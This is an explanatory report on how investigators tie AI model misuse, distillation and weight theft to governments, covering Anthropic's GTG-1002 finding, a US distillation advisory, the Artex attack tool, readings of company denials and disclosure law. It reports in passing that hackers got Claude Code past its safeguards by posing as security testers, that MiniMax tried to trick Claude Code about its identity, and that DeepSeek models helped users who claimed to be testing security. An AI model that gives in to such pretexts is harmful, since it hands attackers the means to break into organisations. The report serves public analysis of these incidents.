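On two of the three features, K3 is much closer to GPT-5.2 than to Claude. The researchers chose the features by hand and called this part of their work exploratory. They compared K3 with Sonnet 4.6, not Fable 5. They also measured conversational style, whereas Anthropic had accused Moonshot of targeting coding, computer vision and the use of software tools. A model could learn to fix programs from Claude's answers without picking up Claude's conversational style.

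The public tests make it fairly likely that Claude's outputs got into K3's training data by some route. They cannot show whether the outputs were collected deliberately or picked up from web pages, and they provide no evidence specific to Fable. The best evidence of deliberate collection is still Anthropic's account of the earlier queries. The claim about Fable rests on information that the US government has not published.

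In a future case, Anthropic could produce better evidence by putting a rare but harmless quirk, such as an invented name for a test file, only in the answers it gives suspicious accounts. If a rival's model later reproduced the quirk, training on the same web data would be a poor explanation, unless the account holder had posted the answers online.

### Weak and strong evidence compared

The table ranks the evidence for each kind of access. Even the strongest evidence does not show whether a government was behind the access, and that requires separate evidence.

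| Kind of access | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a model on public sale | An IP address in the country | Linked accounts with shared payments and matching metadata | Account, payment and prompt records that all lead to the same named people |
| Queries to a restricted model through someone else's login | A screenshot, or a general suspicion | A live demonstration, with an insider explaining the route | The developer finds the demonstration's exact prompts in its logs |
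| Access bought from a reseller | The advertisement, or the model's own answer about its name | Answers that statistical tests can't tell apart from the genuine model's | A buyer's unusual sentence turns up in the developer's logs for that model |
| Copied weights | A poor security rating, or a large transfer with no known purpose | Storage and network records that show an unauthorised copy leaving | A file elsewhere whose numbers match the original |
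| Distillation | The new model calls itself by the old one's name | Bulk queries suited to training, with metadata that leads to the laboratory | The new model reproduces a planted quirk, or the laboratory's training records contain the answers |

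## Tying an intruder to a government

Suppose Anthropic's logs showed beyond doubt that someone in Shanghai had used Mythos through a Glasswing member's login. The user could be a spy, an engineer at a Chinese AI company, a criminal looking for software flaws to sell, or a student who had bought the login. To tie the access to the Chinese government, investigators would have to identify the user and then show a connection between that person and the state. Investigators often identify a group of hackers without learning who, if anyone, gave the orders.

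### How investigators identify hackers

Investigators usually start with the servers, web addresses and accounts the hackers used. Setting these up takes time and money, so hackers reuse them, and a server that turns up in two break-ins suggests the same people were behind both. But hackers also rent servers from one another and take over strangers' machines.

The tool used in an intrusion is good evidence of who did it if only one group has that tool, but not if anyone can download it. Hackers can also fake such evidence. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

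The choice of targets gives some idea of what the hackers wanted. Criminals after money have little use for a foreign ministry's cables, though they may steal them to sell.

Working patterns can also help. If hackers are active from nine to six Beijing time and go quiet over Chinese New Year, they probably work in an office in China. AI makes this clue less useful. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, Claude did 80–90% of the work and, at its peak, made thousands of requests, often several per second. A person had to intervene at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, and only the timing of those decisions would show when people were working.

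An AI company can read what the hackers typed. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave examples of their messages in Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, including "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" When hackers explain to a model what they want, in their own language, they reveal far more than a server address does.

With enough of these clues, analysts can attribute several break-ins to one set of hackers and give the group a label. To name the people or the ministry behind the label, they usually need an informant, an intercepted message or a mistake by the hackers. According to a 2018 report in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, Dutch intelligence got into a security camera at the offices of a Russian hacking group and watched who came and went. Such pictures are stronger evidence than any server log, but a spy agency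 that publishes them loses access to the camera, so the public tends to see the weaker evidence.

### Degrees of state involvement

Even when investigators know who the hackers are, a government's part in their work can range from trying to stop them to employing them. Jason Healey, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, set out ten degrees of state responsibility in *Beyond Attribution* (2012):

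| Healey's category | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Wants to stop the attack but can't |
| State-ignored | Knows about the attack and chooses not to act |
| State-encouraged | Encourages attackers who make their own decisions |
| State-shaped | Gives such attackers some support |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates the attackers, for example by suggesting details of the operation |
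| State-ordered | Directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of members of its own cyber forces, who attack without permission |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own cyber forces |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders working together |

"State-linked" could describe anything from the third row down. The victim's logs may look identical whether officials ignored the hackers or hired them, because the two cases differ in what officials and hackers said to each other.

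Choosing a row can be hard, as a case from August 2026 shows. The FBI traced break-ins at the Federal Reserve, the Senate, NASA and other bodies to a private Chinese company and said the company was selling stolen information to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). If the intelligence services told the company what to steal, the attacks were state-ordered. If the company stole first and looked for a buyer afterwards, "state-encouraged" fits better, because having a regular buyer encourages theft.

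The agencies supported that accusation with a 36-page technical document, FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). (CNMF, the Cyber National Mission Force, is part of the US military's Cyber Command.) Semafor's source had also used the term "China-linked" in June, to describe the group that supposedly had Mythos. In August the term meant that QTFY had Chinese intelligence services as customers, but nobody outside the White House and Semafor's newsroom can say what it meant in June. If the group in the June report was SK Telecom, it doesn't belong on Healey's scale, because Anthropic had given the company its access.

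### Anthropic's finding about GTG-1002

In a November 2025 report, Anthropic described a group of hackers it labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers got past the tool's safeguards by claiming to be security testers working for the targets. They broke into as many as four of the organisations and in some cases stole sensitive information.

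Anthropic said "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. No independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025). Liu Pengyu, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the claim "unfounded speculation".

The company said very little about how it knew, telling reporters that it relied on the hackers' digital infrastructure "as well as other clues". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, praised Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked how it had identified the hackers as Chinese-backed and which organisations they had attacked. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are technical details such as server addresses and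 file fingerprints. Security companies routinely publish these so that others can search their own networks for the same hackers. Indicators would also have let other analysts check whether GTG-1002 matched a group they already knew.

Anthropic had some reason to withhold details, because some could have exposed the victims or helped the hackers work out what to change. It also said it had notified the victims and shared intelligence with the authorities. But publishing a list of server addresses would probably have done little harm, because the hackers already knew that Anthropic had closed their accounts.

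Anthropic's report is good evidence that someone used Claude to attack these organisations, since the company had the prompts and the answers. The company also had little to gain from admitting that its safeguards had failed, although the report did advertise how capable Claude had become. Anthropic is less well placed to judge the Chinese government's role, because an AI company sees only what happens on its own service. To connect that activity with a government, it needs knowledge of Chinese hacking groups, which it has to build up itself or get from others.

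If Anthropic was right, though, a foreign government, or hackers working for one, had used an American frontier model nine months before the June report about Mythos. They needed only query access to the model, which was on public sale in most of the world, though not in China. Anthropic's phrase "state-sponsored" could fit several of Healey's categories, from a private company with some official support to government officers doing the work themselves.

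### The September advisory on distillation

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The advisory, numbered AA26-251A, is the US government's most detailed accusation yet about Chinese companies and American models. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

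The agencies stated as fact that the six companies did this, and used "likely" only for the claim that the Chinese government was aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the government directed the activity, and that even its awareness was an inference.

Saying that a government was aware of the campaigns is a weak accusation. Anthropic had publicly named three of the companies in February, and by July China's Ministry of Commerce was answering such accusations. Chinese officials therefore knew about the allegations, but they may not have known whether they were true. Evidence that officials knew in late 2024, when almost nobody had heard about the campaigns, would be more revealing, but the agencies did not say when they thought the government found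 out.

On Healey's scale, a government that knows about an activity and does nothing has ignored it. CyberScoop reported that the advisory described leaders in Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it. That goes beyond the agencies' executive summary on both points, since "likely aware" is weaker than encouragement and doesn't rule out direction. Healey designed his scale for cyberattacks, whereas much of the distillation consisted of companies breaking an American supplier's terms of use, which few governments would feel obliged to stop.

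The agencies disclosed much more about the companies, listing the American models each had allegedly distilled, often with the period and purpose. MiniMax, for example, allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) listed warning signs for developers, including accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately.

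These signs can't show which country the use comes from, and an ordinary heavy user could trigger several of them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that a customer wrongly flagged this way might never find out, because the agencies also recommended secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers.

In the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies did not explain how they knew which answers went into which Chinese model. The only footnote cites DeepSeek's technical report, which the agencies used to argue that the company's $5.6 million training figure left out the cost of distilled data. The agencies may have had secret intelligence about the training, or they may have inferred the link from the timing and type of the queries.

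Some of the details are also inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before any of the four Claude models on the list came out. It later updated R1 and V3 under the same names, which would explain part of this, but not how it distilled Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download and build on, so Moonshot did not need unauthorised access to use it.

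Errors like these may come from editing and don't mean the accusation is false. But they suggest that the amount of detail in the accusation isn't evidence that anyone has checked it.

The advisory is not fully independent of earlier accusations either, so it is only partly new evidence, even though the three agencies can draw on intelligence that no company has. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cited companies' disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and reported that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had published the MiniMax claim in February. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had separately accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude.

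None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI.

Public evidence of a state connection is better for some other Chinese work on distillation. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* examined published papers and found that researchers working on adversarial distillation had ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry and state-owned research academies. The papers are openly available, so anyone can check this. But they concern academic and military research, and can't show that the government directed the six companies in the advisory.

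### The trial of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the only person in these cases whose accusers had to convince a jury. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

Ding took more than 1,000 files. According to the indictment, he copied material into the notes application on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection at first. The files dealt with Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and the network cards in its data centres. The files could have saved a competitor years in building a computer for training large models. He was not accused of taking a model's weights.

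To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. They did not need to show this for the seven counts of trade-secret theft, a less serious crime. The Justice Department said the evidence included his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. It also said that he planned to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and design chips. Meanwhile, he was setting up his own company in China and telling investors that he could reproduce Google's technology.

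A unanimous jury had to find all this proved beyond reasonable doubt, a stricter test than any company report or government advisory faces. But the jury was deciding what Ding intended, and it could have convicted him even if no Chinese official had heard of him. The verdict therefore shows that he meant to benefit the Chinese state, but not whether anyone in the state encouraged or directed him.

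Prosecutors could meet such a high standard partly because Ding worked in California, where the FBI could search his devices and arrest him. A hacker who reached Mythos from China would probably never appear in an American court, so the strongest evidence likely to emerge is an indictment, which contains only the prosecutors' side of the case.

### A think tank's request

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that a Chinese think tank had asked for access to Mythos but had not received it. American officials presumed that the think tank had the Chinese state's approval.

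The presumption is reasonable within limits. Many Chinese think tanks belong to ministries, state academies or the Communist Party, and their staff would be taking a risk if they approached an American company about a sensitive technology without permission. But permission could mean that a minister sent them, or only that a supervisor saw no harm in asking. Researchers who study AI policy also have their own reason to want to see such a widely discussed model.

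The officials were reasoning from how Chinese institutions usually work. The same reasoning applies to every think tank in China, so it provides little evidence about this one.

The request is also slight evidence that the Chinese government did not yet have Mythos. A state with a copy of the weights, or a reliable stolen login, would have less reason to let a think tank ask for access openly. The evidence is slight because a spy agency would not tell a think tank what it had. The request was refused, so Semafor's source can't have meant this episode unless somebody had badly garbled the story by June.

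### Artex and the December report

On 4 December the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into several government agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. According to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, they used a tool called Artex, which automates cyberattacks. The Chinese embassy denied the claim. In *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, Republic World wrote that China-linked hackers were "likely" responsible, a stronger word than "suspected", but said the extent of the breaches was unclear.

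Use of Artex is poor evidence that a hacker works for China. Anyone could download the tool, which a Chinese engineer published in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. He took it down in October after hackers abused it, but copies kept spreading. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet by early November. The FBI attributed the attacks to "a variety of malicious cyber actors", and some of them were after money.

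Some attributions to China rest on other grounds. The Vanguard USA reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found a group it calls Vapor Panda using Artex to break into about 140 targets in 11 days. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it connects with China. Amazon attributed Artex activity recorded by its decoy systems to several separate China-nexus groups, with moderate confidence. Part of that activity was an attempt to use fake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which looks more like crime than espionage. Amazon's term "China-nexus" may therefore include people with no connection to the government.

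CISA had confirmed the attacks in general terms a few days before the New York Times story. It wrote in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools, including some at federal agencies, but it attributed them only to "cyber threat actors". *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. CISA's account supports the claim that hackers used such tools against the government, but the claim about China still rests on the officials who spoke to the New York Times.

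No public source appears to identify the AI model used in the CIA and FBI breaches. Artex has no model of its own, so its user connects it to an outside one, which can be Claude, GPT, Grok or a Chinese model such as DeepSeek or Kimi. The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). The bureau attributed this to the models' ability, low price and apparent lack of safeguards when a user claims to be testing security.

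DeepSeek is therefore also the best guess for the model used in the agency breaches, though a well-funded spy service may care less about price than the average user of Artex. If the guess is right, the hackers did not need access to any American model. They may still have benefited indirectly from American models, because the September advisory accuses DeepSeek of training on answers from Claude and GPT.

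The hackers in the CIA and FBI networks could still have used an American model. The largest campaign Amazon recorded was a mass theft of the keys that customers use to access AI models, and the thieves used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more. If the hackers used stolen keys to connect Artex to Claude or GPT, their requests would have gone through the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider, and one of those companies may still have the logs.

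## How to weigh official silence and company denials

Neither the White House nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed or flatly denied that a China-linked group used Mythos without permission. A useful way to weigh such responses is to compare how likely each would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, which depends on exactly what the official or company said. Otherwise, people can read the same response as a cover-up if they already believe the claim, or as a sign that nothing happened if they doubt it.

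### Five ways of not confirming a claim

No reply is the weakest evidence, because it often means only that the reporter published before the press office answered. Semafor first wrote, on a Saturday, that Anthropic, the White House and David Sacks "did not immediately respond to requests for comment". Anthropic replied later that day.

An organisation that refuses to comment has at least decided not to answer, though many refuse by habit. When reporters asked Amazon whether it had warned the government about a jailbreak, a spokesperson said that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company doesn't share the details. Several outlets later confirmed that Amazon had been talking to officials, but the company could have given the same answer if it had not.

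Even this refusal slightly favored Amazon's account. The phrase "seek our counsel" implies that the government came to Amazon, whereas Semafor's source said Amazon had informed the government. Nolan wrote that it was unclear which had happened. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had reason to prefer the version in which it only answered a question.

Intelligence agencies have a stricter refusal, the Glomar response, in which they neither confirm nor deny that something exists. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the CIA would not say whether it had any.

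A Glomar response, a refusal to confirm or deny, protects secrets only if an agency also gives it when there is nothing to hide. If an agency denied every false report and refused to comment only on true ones, its refusals would reveal which reports were true. A Glomar response should therefore not change a reader's estimate of whether a report is true. An agency can keep refusing even after a leak, because American courts generally don't treat a secret as public until it has been officially acknowledged.

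In a narrow denial, the speaker denies something close to the claim but not the claim itself. A company accused of losing its model's weights might say that no customer data was affected. "We have no evidence of unauthorised access" is another example, and its value depends on how hard the company looked and whether it still had the logs.

A full denial covers the whole claim and leaves no obvious way for it to be true. It is usually the strongest evidence of the five, but some speakers issue full denials regardless of the facts. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and he answered, "No, sir." Three months later, documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the agency was collecting their phone records in bulk. The Chinese government rejects American accusations of hacking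 and distillation so routinely that another rejection is hardly evidence.

### Putting numbers on the responses

In the earlier invented example, a reader of Semafor's report ended up giving a 25% chance that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos without permission. Each row of this table starts again from 25%, and its numbers are also invented.

| Response | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
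|---|---|---|---|---|
| The White House stays silent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | about 27% |
| An agency gives the Glomar response it always gives | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Anthropic issues a narrow denial | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | about 22% |
| Anthropic issues a full denial | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | about 8% |

White House silence is slight evidence that the claim is true, because officials sometimes deny false stories and have less reason to deny true ones. The effect is small because they have good reasons to keep quiet in both cases. The evidence for a true claim may be secret, and correcting a false one would weaken the case for export controls that they had just imposed.

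The narrow denial lowers the estimate only slightly, because Anthropic would probably have issued one even if the claim was false. About 200 organisations could use Mythos, and no company could check every login at all of them in an afternoon, so a careful lawyer would let Anthropic deny only what it knew. The table therefore puts the chance of a full denial at only 20% even if nobody had broken in.

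Taking both the White House's silence and Anthropic's narrow denial into account leaves the estimate at about 24%, almost exactly where it started. This assumes that neither response influenced the other, which may be wrong, since the White House and Anthropic were negotiating that week and each had reason not to provoke the other.

### What Anthropic said in June

Anthropic made two public statements that weekend. The first, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), came out on Friday evening, before Semafor's article. The company wrote that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern" and that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, but it did not mention China.

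This omission is weak evidence about whether an intrusion happened. Nobody had publicly alleged one yet, so Anthropic had nothing to deny. If officials had told Anthropic about a Chinese intruder, it might have volunteered that, but a company trying to calm its customers could also have left it out.

The second statement was a spokesperson's reply to Semafor. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), the spokesperson said that officials "didn't raise Chinese access to Mythos" during their "conversations around the Fable jailbreak". The spokesperson added that Anthropic does not allow people to use its products from within China.

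The first half of the reply is about a conversation. It could be true whether nobody in China had ever accessed Mythos or a Chinese group had used it for weeks and officials had kept this from the company.

The words "around the Fable jailbreak" also matter. According to WIRED, the White House had asked Anthropic in early June to cut off SK Telecom because of that company's alleged ties to China. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover that exchange, because it took place before anyone had found the jailbreak. Nolan dropped the qualifying words when she reported the statement, so her readers would have thought that officials had never brought up Chinese access at all, which was at best misleading if WIRED's account is right.

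Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for the qualification. Semafor asked whether the White House had communicated its concerns, and the spokesperson may have answered only about the talks that led to the order. A person close to Anthropic later told WIRED that the company considered SK Telecom a separate issue. But the wording also let Anthropic avoid discussing a customer that owned some of its shares and arguing in public about how it chose its customers.

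The second half of the reply is not evidence for or against a breach, because Anthropic would have had the same ban whether or not anyone had broken it. Distillers had evaded the ban through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and it has no bearing on a customer in Seoul with ties to China. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic "blocks" access from inside China, while Nolan wrote "prohibits". A block is a technical barrier, so "blocks" makes the company sound better protected.

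Anthropic did not say that it had looked for Chinese access and found none, or that it was investigating. In the contractor case in April, it had said it was investigating, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. The contrast is a little suspicious, but Bloomberg had given the company far more to check than Semafor did.

Anthropic was also negotiating with the officials it would have had to contradict. Axios reported that the company needed to apply for individual licences under the order and faced financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic called the affair "a misunderstanding". A public argument about whether China had got into its best model would not have helped the company in the talks or in selling its shares to the public later in the year.

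The spokesperson's reply is perhaps more useful as evidence of what the White House believed than as a denial. Officials who believed that an intruder was using Mythos would have had good reason to ask Anthropic to search its logs and close the account. If they never raised the subject during a day of urgent calls, they probably did not think an intruder still had access. That fits the theory that Semafor's "China-linked group" was SK Telecom, which had already lost its access. Officials could also have kept quiet to protect a secret source, or because they did not trust Anthropic. If the company's account of the calls was false, officials could easily have contradicted it, and there is no public sign that they did.

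### Anthropic's delay over the list of customers

Officials had already drawn a conclusion from Anthropic's earlier silence. Gyu (2026), in *Did the U.S. government's export restrictions on Anthropic's model*, relayed the Washington Post's report that Anthropic told the government that about 50 more organisations had access to Mythos. According to White House officials, the company then did not name them for several days, and the administration began to consider export controls.

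A delay like this is better evidence than a press office's "no comment", because Anthropic had submitted an earlier list for approval and must have known that officials would want the names. But the company may simply have promised its customers confidentiality and needed their consent. The account of the delay also comes from officials who were defending their decision.

### What three Korean denials revealed

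After the Washington Post reported that an unnamed South Korean telecom company was involved, all three of the country's big carriers denied the allegations, but their denials differed. LG Uplus said it had never applied for access to Mythos, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. KT said it had never had access. SK Telecom, by contrast, said the claims in the foreign media "lack verified facts" and that it had no ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

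A narrow denial is most revealing when others in the same position have issued broader ones. Two of the companies had denied having access, while the third, SK Telecom, had denied only the reason for losing it. SK Telecom could hardly have denied having access, because it had announced that itself. Anyone who compared the replies could have guessed which carrier the Post meant.

### What David Sacks said

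David Sacks gave the fullest public defence of the order on X on 13 June. He had recently left his job as the White House's AI czar but still helped lead a council that advises the president on science and technology. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

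Sacks said the post described what he believed to be true after "a number of conversations with folks inside and outside government". His account was therefore secondhand, and someone he spoke to may have left China out.

In the extracts quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), Sacks warned that if Fable's safeguards failed, the abilities of Mythos would be exposed "to people who shouldn't have them", the one phrase in the post that could include a Chinese group. But he was describing what could follow from a jailbreak, and did not say that any such people had used the model.

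His omission of China is more surprising than Anthropic's, because a Chinese intrusion would have strengthened his argument. He also rejected another explanation, that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Someone setting out all the reasons for the order would probably have mentioned a Chinese intrusion if he knew of one and was free to say so.

He may not have been free to say so. If the suspicion came from secret intelligence, he could not properly have posted it on X. If it concerned SK Telecom, he may have wanted to avoid embarrassing a South Korean company and its government. He also may not have been told, or may have thought the matter too minor to include. And he posted before Semafor published its article, so he was not declining to confirm a widely discussed claim.

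The SK Telecom affair is a partial test of how much could be inferred from Sacks's silence. A person close to the administration later told WIRED that the affair contributed to the order. If so, Sacks gave only some of the reasons, and it would be wrong to conclude from his post that the White House had no worries about China. It might still be right to doubt that there had been a Chinese break-in.

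### Bloomberg's story about server chips

The best-known case of a full denial defeating a well-sourced story is from October 2018. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on circuit boards for servers made by Supermicro, an American company with suppliers in China. The chips supposedly gave the attackers access to the networks of almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people, including current and former national security officials and people inside Apple and Amazon.

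By number of sources alone, this story was far stronger than Semafor's. But Apple said it had never found malicious chips in any of its servers, had never had any contact with the FBI about such an incident, and was under no gag order. Each statement closed off a way the story might have been true despite the denial. Amazon's head of cloud security wrote that the company had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in the Supermicro boards in its systems.

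The companies would have taken a serious risk by lying. Both were publicly traded, so a false statement about something important to investors could have exposed them to prosecution and lawsuits. Any one of several former employees could also have disproved their claims with a document or a photograph. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Supermicro later hired an outside firm to examine its boards, which found nothing.

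Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one with more sources in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. A defender of the story can argue that the companies' spokespeople denied it in good faith, because only a few cleared employees would have known about a secret counter-espionage investigation. This is possible, but it gets harder to believe each year, because the chips were supposedly in many companies' machines and any of those companies could have shown one to a reporter.

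The 17 people did not necessarily all lie. Some may have known about real problems with Supermicro equipment, such as infected software, and others may have heard about the chips from colleagues.

Anthropic's statement in June had none of the features that made Apple's persuasive. Its spokesperson did not say that the company had looked for an intruder, that it had never discussed a China-linked user with the government, or that it was free to speak. Readers should therefore not treat it as the same kind of answer, but they should not hold Anthropic to quite the same standard either, because Apple had months to prepare its answers to Bloomberg's questions and Anthropic had a few hours.

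### OpenAI's silence after the 2023 breach

In the opposite case, a company kept quiet about a real intrusion. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

The public learned of this only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's executives had told employees at a company meeting in April 2023 and had informed the board. They decided not to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

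The company may have been sincere in giving these reasons, but they show how much a company decides alone when nobody can compel it to disclose. It judged what the hacker had taken, who the hacker was and whether national security was at stake. An outside investigator might have agreed on all three points, but none had the chance to check them.

During those months, OpenAI's silence looked no different from that of a company that hadn't been hacked. The secret lasted more than a year, although anyone at the April meeting could have leaked it. This somewhat weakens the argument that a Chinese intrusion into Mythos would surely have come out by December 2026. The comparison is limited because many reporters have been looking into Mythos, while few were looking for a breach at OpenAI in 2023.

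### What the law requires companies to disclose

A company's silence is better evidence that nothing happened if the law would have required it to disclose an incident. Four sets of rules come closest to covering foreign access to a frontier model.

| Rules | Which incidents count | Who hears, and how soon | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), rule adopted in 2023 | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors in a listed company | Investors, within four business days after the company decides that it matters | The main facts, in a public filing |
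| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, if it leads to death or injury, along with certain other dangerous events | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days, or another authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Anonymous totals in a yearly report, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | After amendments, much the same kinds of event as in California | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly reports from the office |
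| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 | Serious incidents, including a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights | The European Commission's AI Office, within five days for such a breach | Normally nothing about a particular incident |

Only the SEC's rule routinely makes particular incidents public, and it applies only to listed companies. Anthropic was private in June, so the rule did not require it to report an intrusion into Mythos. Its shares began trading in November, so it would now have to report a new intrusion if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A theft of the weights would almost certainly meet that test, but a few hours of queries through a customer's stolen login might not.

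Even a listed company can lawfully stay silent for a while. The four-day deadline starts when the company decides that an incident matters, not when it discovers the incident, though it must decide without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can then postpone the filing if it would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, then another 30, and then 60 more in extraordinary circumstances. To delay beyond those 120 days, the company needs a special order from the SEC.

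The Justice Department has used this power. In April 2024 AT&T, the American telephone company, learned that hackers had taken records of nearly all its mobile customers' calls and texts. The department twice authorised a delay, and the company disclosed the theft in July, 12 weeks after learning of it. Officials would probably ask for a similar delay if China were suspected of stealing a frontier model.

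Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a newspaper reports a theft of weights from a listed AI company, and a reader gives the report a 25% chance of being true. A year later, the company has filed nothing. If the company would certainly have noticed a theft, and would have stayed silent only 30% of the time after one, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and the estimate falls to about 9%. But a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, whatever disclosure law requires. If it would have missed half of all such thefts, the ratio is 0.65 and the estimate falls only to about 18%.

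California's definition is narrow. If a foreign spy agency copied all of a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state unless somebody was hurt. New York's legislature originally passed a broader law that counted theft of weights or unauthorised use of a model if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. That version could have covered a break-in at Mythos. Later amendments brought it close to California's.

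SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A company that falsely denied the theft of a dangerous model might break this rule, so a flat denial deserves a little more weight than it otherwise would. A narrowly worded denial would be harder to challenge.

The European code has the most suitable definition because it covers the theft of weights even if no one has been hurt. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Whether a stolen customer login would count as a serious breach is debatable. The AI Office must keep companies' confidential information secret, so it and the company could be the only ones who know about an incident.

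None of these laws would clearly have required Anthropic to tell the public about an intruder using Mythos in the spring of 2026. OpenAI could probably still keep a breach like its 2023 one from the public today, as long as it remained a private company and the hacker took no customers' personal data.

A letter from a member of Congress carries less force than any of these rules. After Anthropic disclosed several other cybersecurity incidents in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar sent it a list of questions. When Anthropic replied, he complained that it had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A member of Congress can publicise a refusal like this, but needs a committee's subpoena to compel a reply.

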